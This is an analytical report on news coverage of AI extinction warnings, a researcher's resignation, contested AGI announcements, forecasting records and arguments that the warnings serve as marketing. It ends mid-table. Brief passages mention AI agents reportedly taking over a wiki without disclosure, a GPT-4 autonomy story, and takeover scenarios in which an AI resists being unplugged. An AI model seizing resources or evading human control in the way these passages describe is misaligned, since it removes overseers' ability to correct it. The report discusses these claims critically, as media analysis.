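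Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This claim is much easier to investigate than the 10% figure, because alignment is part of Hubinger's job and reporters could have asked the company for whatever plan it did have. Lichtenberg mentioned both, but the headline used the percentage.

### Asking how it would happen

Several outlets asked how AI could kill everyone. According to Israel Hayom, The Wall Street Journal explained that people who expect extinction rarely imagine a robot uprising like the one in *Terminator*. Brumfiel asked in a piece for NPR whether extinction could happen and how. Axios published an explainer on 9 September that described the main routes. But Scribner wrote in its opening that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of extinction within ten years. "Acknowledged" implies a fact, but Hubinger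 had offered an opinion. "Non-zero" is also a strange way to report an estimate above 10%, because it would be equally true of one in a billion.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, made the most detailed demand for a mechanism in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

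People who expect extinction often answer that nobody can predict the moves of a far cleverer opponent. If they are right, the lack of a detailed story weakens their case less than Marcus thinks, but it leaves journalists with very little to check. Marcus claims more in his title than his argument supports, since a missing mechanism is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that extinction won't happen. He sounded less certain in June 2023, when Taipei Times (2023) quoted him on how AI might help to start a nuclear war and reported him as saying "Extinction? I don't know."

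### Whom reporters asked

Huamani's report for the Associated Press quoted Coxon at length but didn't quote any outside experts. Huamani asked Coxon and both companies for comment and received none in time, which may excuse a first-day story. But an independent researcher could have explained within a few minutes that experts disagree about extinction.

The BBC did better a week later. On 15 September, by Marcus's account in Marcus (2026), *Sam Altman says trust me*, it played clips of Sam Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, and then let him respond. He found none of the three credible, and he gave the BBC credit for letting him rebut them. Huang's reassurance therefore faced the same criticism as Sanders' alarm. Coverage that only pits a sceptic against someone giving a warning leaves out the commercial interests on the optimistic side.

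Critics also objected to reporters' assumptions about expertise. Ball complained that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus said that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, having worked with them for three years, but that his training gave him no special knowledge of how a war between people and machines would go. He said the media too rarely make this distinction.

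Axios took nearly the opposite view. Its editors had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. These people also see models before the public does, so the editors thought it "reckless not to take them seriously". Dozens of private conversations are good evidence that the fear is real, and early access helps insiders judge how fast the models improve. Neither is much evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since nobody has observed one. An outlet could follow Marcus' distinction by quoting insiders on what they have seen and asking other specialists, such as experts in biological weapons or military strategy, about the rest.

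### What Coxon owned and what he had seen

The most useful reporting of the first two days was Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview in which Coxon disclosed his finances. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four months, so he would gain nothing if his warning raised Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

Later reports often left out that last detail. Gizmodo wrote that Coxon would not profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Forlini said that giving up his Anthropic shares protected him from the charge of cashing in on the company's upcoming IPO. Both statements are true, but Huamani had reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares too. Any article that vouched for Coxon's independence should have mentioned his OpenAI shares, though they don't make him insincere, particularly as he had accused OpenAI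 of gambling with people's lives.

Axios also learned that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would do so under pressure, because a company that has to race must "cut corners". This changes how his public accusation that neither company was "acting responsibly" should be read, and partly answers his critics. Forlini had complained that he offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he had disclosed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. At least at Anthropic, Coxon had no safety compromises of this kind to document. He was objecting to a race between companies, and The Next Web was right that his argument was more specific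 than the summaries of it. Axios nevertheless called him a whistleblower in its headline.

Other people attacked Coxon personally. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's conclusion, defended him against several false or unsupported stories. Some people misstated how long he had worked at Anthropic, perhaps because of an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Someone claimed in a thread, without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative, and somebody called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Ball makes a milder form of the same mistake in a more serious article, where he calls Coxon a junior researcher and suggests that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers", though Hubinger leads a research team.

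In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he first accepted the popular story that Coxon was a programmer who had grown alarmed at his own work. But he came to believe that Coxon had feared AGI before joining either company, and had chosen when to go public with help from a network of like-minded people who knew how to handle the media. He still thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

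On 24 September the publication Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm, DEY., had booked Coxon's interviews (post copied by the forum user SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. On 25 September the conservative site RedState published Smith (2026), *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, in which the "receipts" were claims from anonymous sources.

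If the allegation is true, Coxon's denial was false, which would matter to anyone relying on his word. It would also help explain how he reached so many studios so quickly. But campaigners of all kinds use publicists, and using one has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Hubinger and Marks had also confirmed, under their own names, the central claim about what people at Anthropic believe.

### What studies of AI news have measured

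Examples from a single month can't show what coverage is usually like, so researchers collect a defined set of articles and count what is in them, a method called content analysis. Pedersen's *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2024) applies this method to two publications with serious reputations, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist*. Pedersen searched a news database for every article that mentioned ChatGPT up to 20 May 2023 and found 71 from the newspaper and 20 from the magazine. Of these, 55 contained words connected with education, and Pedersen and a research assistant looked for four recurring themes in them.

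| Theme | The Globe and Mail (44 articles) | The Economist (11 articles) | Share of all 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming scope of AI's capabilities | 19 | 8 | 49% |
| Vulnerability, fear and existential risk | 17 | 2 | 35% |
| Impending job loss | 14 | 4 | 33% |
| Descriptions of AI as human-like | 5 | 1 | 11% |

An article could contain several themes. The 35% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these articles that discussed extinction, because the theme also covers other kinds of fear and vulnerability. A larger share dwelt on how much AI can do, so journalists in this sample were more often impressed by AI than frightened of it.

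Pedersen also describes a "crisis of ethos", in which scientists and company heads publicly expressed alarm about their own inventions, but does not count how often the articles quoted such people, so the study can't show what share of sources came from the industry. It also can't show whether coverage of extinction crowds out coverage of present harms, such as biased or faulty systems, because none of the four themes covers those harms. The sample ended ten days before the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, so it can serve only as a starting point for measuring change up to 2026. The sampled articles were also about education, an odd place to look for warnings of extinction, and a wider sample might give a higher or lower figure.

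### Whether human-like descriptions change readers' views

Some critics object to the vocabulary of AI news. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, a post on the technology site Techdirt, argues that "rogue" is a human-like term that suits clickbait headlines and hides important issues. The word can draw attention away from the company's behaviour by focusing on the agents'. In Moody's account, for example, OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, and had not disclosed it.

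*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes what readers think. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through an online platform and asked for their views on AI before and after they read a text of seven or eight pages. The text was about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text had two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers removed people who had failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

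The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including fear of losing control, blame for harms and AI's effect on society. When they pooled both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This method can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent, which is more informative than failing to find one.

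Another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37), but the result for losing control of AI was inconclusive. The excerpts apparently made people feel worse about AI in general without clearly persuading them of the particular danger described.

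This part of the experiment compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have guessed what the study was about and replied accordingly. The questions on safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, which could have hidden or exaggerated a change. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single session can't reproduce years of headlines. Still, their results suggest that editors who want to avoid misleading readers should consider whether a frightening claim is sound before they worry about verbs such as "think".

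### Too credulous, or too inattentive?

Critics have complained since at least the time of the pause letter that journalists spread these warnings without testing them. In spring 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that prestigious outlets had adopted tabloid scaremongering. Her main examples were an essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in the New York Times and one by Yudkowsky in Time. Both were opinion pieces by outsiders, so they show what editors were willing to publish but little about how reporters work. Pedersen's counts give her limited support, because fear was a common theme in two sober publications, but the counts don't show whether the journalists had tested the claims behind it.

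Ball repeated the complaint in October 2026, saying there had been "remarkably" little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. By then Marcus had criticized the lack of a mechanism, Forlini had asked for evidence and NPR had asked whether extinction could happen at all. But much of the scrutiny had gone to Coxon himself, including his shares, seniority and alleged publicist. Hubinger's 10% figure had received far less, so Ball's criticism fits the treatment of that figure better than the coverage as a whole.

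Others think the press and public lost interest in the warnings for years. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how everyone seemed to be talking about extinction in 2023, and "then: we moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's parties. Axios wrote in September 2026 that millions of people had just "discovered" that researchers calculate the odds of extinction.

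The warnings never disappeared from the news. When company heads signed the extinction statement in May 2023, NPR (2023) interviewed the computer scientist Scott Niekum, who also signed it. In September 2025, NPR explained p(doom) to its listeners in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025). The New York Times gave Yudkowsky and Soares' book a negative review that year. YouGov had already found widespread concern about the basic idea in April 2023, so the public had heard of it too. Coverage may well have decreased between these occasions, but a handful of examples can't establish that. The small audiences for Leike and Sharma can't either, because they are evidence about readers' interest rather than reporters'.

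Some earlier coverage is open to the first complaint instead. In February 2024, two and a half years before Coxon's post, Axios proposed to "set aside for one column" whether AI would save or destroy humanity and to focus on what AI's creators were saying. The column told readers that the warnings existed but left them to judge whether the warnings were sound.

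## How are announcements of AGI received, and how have they turned out?

The earliest dates that heads of AI companies gave for AGI have passed, and few researchers outside those companies think it arrived on time. But people who expected slow progress have made bigger errors since 2025, including one of almost three decades. Both sides' narrower predictions are easier to score than their predictions about AGI, because there is no agreed definition of AGI.

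### What counts as AGI, and the contract that depended on it

OpenAI alone has published two definitions of AGI. The one in its charter is about economically valuable work, and the other is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter" does not specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

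*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, defines AGI more strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that did most paid work but needed far more practice than a person to learn a new game would be AGI by OpenAI's charter but not by ARC Prize's definition. People can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

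For several years, OpenAI also had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft, its biggest early backer, had one to dispute it. Their agreement limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement, but the panel apparently never had to rule. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

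OpenAI therefore no longer has a contractual motive to announce AGI. It also no longer has to convince a panel if it does.

### Altman's claim in January 2025, and GPT-5

In early January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME pointed out that AGI has no universally accepted definition. Critics objected at once, according to a press report reposted as Kowatek's *Sam Altman says “we are now confident*, which also called AI agents the industry's latest marketing trend. Some fans read teasers from OpenAI's employees as signs that the company already had AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 January Altman was telling them to cut their expectations "100x".

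Outsiders can't check Altman's claim to know how to build AGI until somebody builds it. In the same post, he made a more testable prediction, that during 2025 "we may see" AI agents take up jobs and make a real difference to companies' output. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, marks this as missed. That is fair given how people understood the prediction, though strictly speaking a prediction that something "may" happen can't fail.

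GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected a leap towards AGI. The researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave a more measured account in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, using figures from the non-profit METR. METR estimates the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. That length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but it had come without any very large jumps, and he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much more. People who judged GPT-5 by the size of the jump could easily miss that the trend had sped up.

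### Musk's and Amodei's dates

When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Late in 2024 he said that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo compared this and similar forecasts with a study in which the average expert expected slower progress.

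The experts were right about that date. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, which surprised the blogger ddxgz (*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). Both models beat most people at many other tasks, but they fell short of what Musk had promised.

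Amodei's best-known missed prediction came in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger also counts this one as missed. When challenged, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic. He hadn't said in March whose code he meant, and most listeners would have assumed he meant everybody's.

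The deadlines for two of the larger forecasts that Gizmodo collected have not yet passed. Amodei said that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, so he has until the end of 2027. Altman thought AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts. Only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extravagant, so its low success rate may not reflect forecasts in general. One of the four misses, an old forecast that radiologists would become obsolete, also didn't come from a company head.

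Todd (2026) judges the companies more favourably in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that the companies' leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd has a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also published his own misses, and the two clear ones among his formal forecasts both predicted slower progress than occurred.

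### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI came closest to announcing AGI on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date AGI's arrival to about then, adding "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

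When asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could use without any downside. Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

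Researchers were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. That standard is demanding, since a system could fail it and still outperform people at most paid work. Johnson, whose objection is harder to answer, didn't think Astra was AGI on the public evidence, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it against.

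Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test he declared "saturated", meaning that it had no room left to measure improvement. ARC Prize had run Astra in two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra decided which notes to keep as it played, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in the other, which used OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. In that second setup, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It called Astra's performance a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

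Much of the press repeated the higher number without the explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard setup, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison was still an eightfold rise. The Next Web admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

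### Forecasts that were too slow

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 expected that AI would still need more moves than people even after it could solve the games, but that expectation proved wrong within six months. Many other forecasters also underestimated AI, and several of the forecasts Todd collected were off by a wide margin.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
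| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

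Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

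In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this sort of progress. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong about Schmidt's forecast, though he had been right to doubt Musk's date. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research group, compared a survey's forecasts of AI test scores in 2025 with the results and found that most median forecasts were close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error, about 20 points on a cybersecurity test, was again an underestimate. Todd says his own early forecasts missed because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

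Some sceptical forecasts have held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work. The lack of a large effect is therefore some evidence against Brockman's announcement, although companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

### The forecasters who changed their minds twice

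*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives during 2027. It became the best-known AI forecast of its year. The title misled many readers, because the writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave superhuman AI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025.

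Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, then wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his group's timelines were now a bit longer still. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* both reported this as a postponement. Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", added that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, felt he had been misled.

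In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. The scenario is running late, but it is far from fiction. By April the group was already moving its dates earlier again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

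A much bigger change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is more useful than most definitions of AGI because it depends on what a company would choose, not on what intelligence is. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

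Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and the case for 2027 is much weaker at the low end of that range. Lifland and colleagues also said they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but doubted these would change the conclusion.

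Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026) on the government-technology news site Nextgov/FCW. These revisions show that AI was advancing faster than people who follow the evidence closely had expected. The new dates are still forecasts, and about a year earlier Kokotajlo's group had moved its dates later.

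### What the public expects

Pollsters usually ask whether people are worried about AI, and much less often whether they think AGI is near. An exception is the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked members of the public, AI experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI, and reported on the survey in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026). The institute has run this panel since the summer of 2025, and Todd drew on its forecasts for his comparison.

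On the narrower questions that have already been resolved, members of the public on the panel expected less progress than AI went on to make. They evidently hadn't adopted the companies' timetable. They may not be typical, though, since people who agree to make repeated forecasts about AI probably follow it more closely than most.

A poll that asked whether AGI already exists, without defining it, would be hard to interpret. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day might say yes and someone waiting for a robot that can cook dinner would say no, even if they agreed on the facts.

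### Premature claims and false ones

Musk's prediction that AI would become smarter than any human in 2025 was premature, but it could still happen later. The same is true of Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. How much such errors matter depends on how late the predicted development arrives. According to Todd, the company heads' nearer-term forecasts are usually late by a year or less.

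Other claims misdescribe something that has already happened, so later progress can't make them true. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. A year later AI had solved hundreds of open problems, but that doesn't make Weil's claim true, because GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and had not solved those ten itself.

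The comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% was false in the same way, although the improvement behind it was real. Critics who treat every failed claim as hype and enthusiasts who say every critic was eventually proved wrong both miss the difference between a false claim and a real improvement.

Brockman's "AGI era" is harder to classify. A claim is premature if it depends on a condition that hasn't yet been met, but Brockman gave no condition and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". That vagueness makes his announcement hard to disprove, and it also means he told listeners little about Astra beyond what its test results showed.

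In November 2026 a video clip spread online in which Altman seemed to announce that OpenAI had achieved AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, explained that the clip had been taken out of context. At a conference held by the news outlet Semafor, an interviewer had asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. He replied that, as with AGI, it was hard to say that it didn't exist yesterday and does today. He added that OpenAI was already using AI to speed up work on its next models. When asked about AI that designs its own successors without human supervision, he said the company had "absolutely not" achieved it.

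## What is the argument that the warnings are marketing, and do the speakers believe them?

Brockman had an obvious reason to welcome reporters to the "AGI era", since OpenAI was launching a product that day. A company's reason for wanting people to think its technology could kill them is less obvious. Many critics answer that the warnings also promote the product, because a machine that could end the world must be worth paying for. There is good evidence that several of the best-known people who issue these warnings believe them, which answers the critics who accuse them of lying. But it does little to answer the many critics who accept that the speakers are sincere and think the warnings help the companies anyway.

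### From "criti-hype" to "doom trolling"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to mean "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Richard Seymour notes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel's targets were critics of technology. Someone who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, has believed the app maker's boast and is spreading it. In 2024, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who deplore technology's harms in public often choose to study fashionable new inventions that few people use yet and that haven't hurt anyone.

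In 2023 other writers made a similar complaint about the companies themselves. The day after the extinction statement that May, The Conversation published an article by an AGI researcher who saw "commercial incentives to manufacture fear". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in the science magazine Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing" and thought that market forces had helped to produce the statement. But he knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends and thought most of them were genuinely worried.

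By 2026 some critics were describing the warnings as a deliberate strategy. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries later copied them. He argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to direct attention away from the harm their products do now and towards a much larger harm they might do one day.

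In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He was reacting to an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wants AI companies to behave like other makers of consumer products, which explain what their products are good for and promise not to cause a catastrophe.

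Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted several more versions of the argument. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) gave profit as the motive, and its headline continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Seymour's article came out the same day. In October, Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued more mildly that the same statement can be both a real alarm and an advertisement (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio, 2026).

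Vinsel's word fits only if the hype is false, and Todd judges that company heads have exaggerated the speed of progress only slightly. Seymour objects to a later step in the argument for extinction risk, one that forecasts of test scores can't settle. He says that an AI model has "goals" only in the sense that the word helps researchers predict its output, and that people who warn of extinction treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as survival.

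### Four ways a warning could pay

Critics describe four ways in which a warning might help the company behind it, often several at once.

The simplest version of the argument is that the warnings attract customers and investors. An AI that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily capable, so it could easily do office work. A business that doesn't buy it will therefore fall behind its competitors, and an investor who stays out will miss a fortune. Serazio writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Calo extended the reasoning to governments, which might conclude that they can't invest too little or regulate too much, because China could then build such an AI first.

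The doubtful step in the argument is that customers who hear AI is dangerous will conclude that it is useful. Nobody buys asbestos because it is deadly, and Kayser-Bril himself points out that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. The step is more plausible for AI, because the abilities that would make it dangerous, such as planning and writing code, are also the ones customers want. But a customer could just as reasonably decide not to give such a system access to the company's files.

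Companies can also make a single model look more formidable than it is. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others repeat. OpenAI had published almost the same story in GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's training and failures, but left out the prompts and interventions of the people who took part. Quanta suggests that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it was because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made GPT-4 seem more independent than it had been. The motive is a guess, though, and a company that wanted only to look impressive could have left GPT-4's other failures out of the document.

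Another argument is that the warnings help the companies by distracting people from other problems. The public and politicians have limited time and money, so the more they spend on extinction, the less they spend on biased systems, surveillance or lost jobs. The companies then avoid the expense of fixing those problems. Calo predicted that action on extinction would cost them very little by comparison, perhaps some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Kayser-Bril compares the warnings to Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, an imaginary high-speed transport system, in 2013, which he says was meant to undermine plans for a railway in California.

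Calo's prediction was reasonable for a 22-word statement that contained no specific proposal. It fits the proposals of 2026 less well, because giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee and legally limiting the speed of development would burden a company much more than a workshop would.

The third mechanism works through regulation. If AI could kill everyone, governments should let only trustworthy companies build it. Proving this takes tests, lawyers and licences that start-ups and volunteer projects can't afford, so the large companies that can afford them face less competition. The Conversation's article explains why large companies might have wanted this in 2023. Most of the methods behind ChatGPT were public, and a memo that had apparently leaked from Google was titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". A moat is anything that protects a business from competitors.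 Altman had suggested that the US government issue licences for training AI models, which Emad Mostaque of Stability AI called "a kinda moat". Mostaque had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so a person could take the danger seriously and still distrust licensing.

Some on the political right share this suspicion. In September 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) that fear of superintelligence was making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

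Finally, talking about danger can improve a company's reputation, because admitting that its technology is dangerous sounds honest. Customers, officials and job applicants may then trust it more than competitors that say nothing. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng imagines a company making this appeal by saying, "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" He adds that fear also brings a company cheap publicity, and that people who sell compliance services profit if lawmakers pass more regulations.

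These mechanisms don't fit together very well. A company that wants to distract politicians from regulating AI would prefer them to do nothing, while one that wants rules to keep out competitors needs them to act. Both could be true of different laws, as Kayser-Bril seems to think when he says that the companies feared the EU's AI Act and also presented themselves as the only people able to control their creations. But a critic who uses whichever mechanism suits the latest news can explain anything a company says, treating a request for regulation as an attempt to shut out rivals and opposition to regulation as a sign that the company was never worried.

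### Lying, repeating what pays, or helping by accident

People who call the warnings marketing may be making any of three accusations, and evidence against one is often irrelevant to the others.

| Accusation | Who comes closest to making it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
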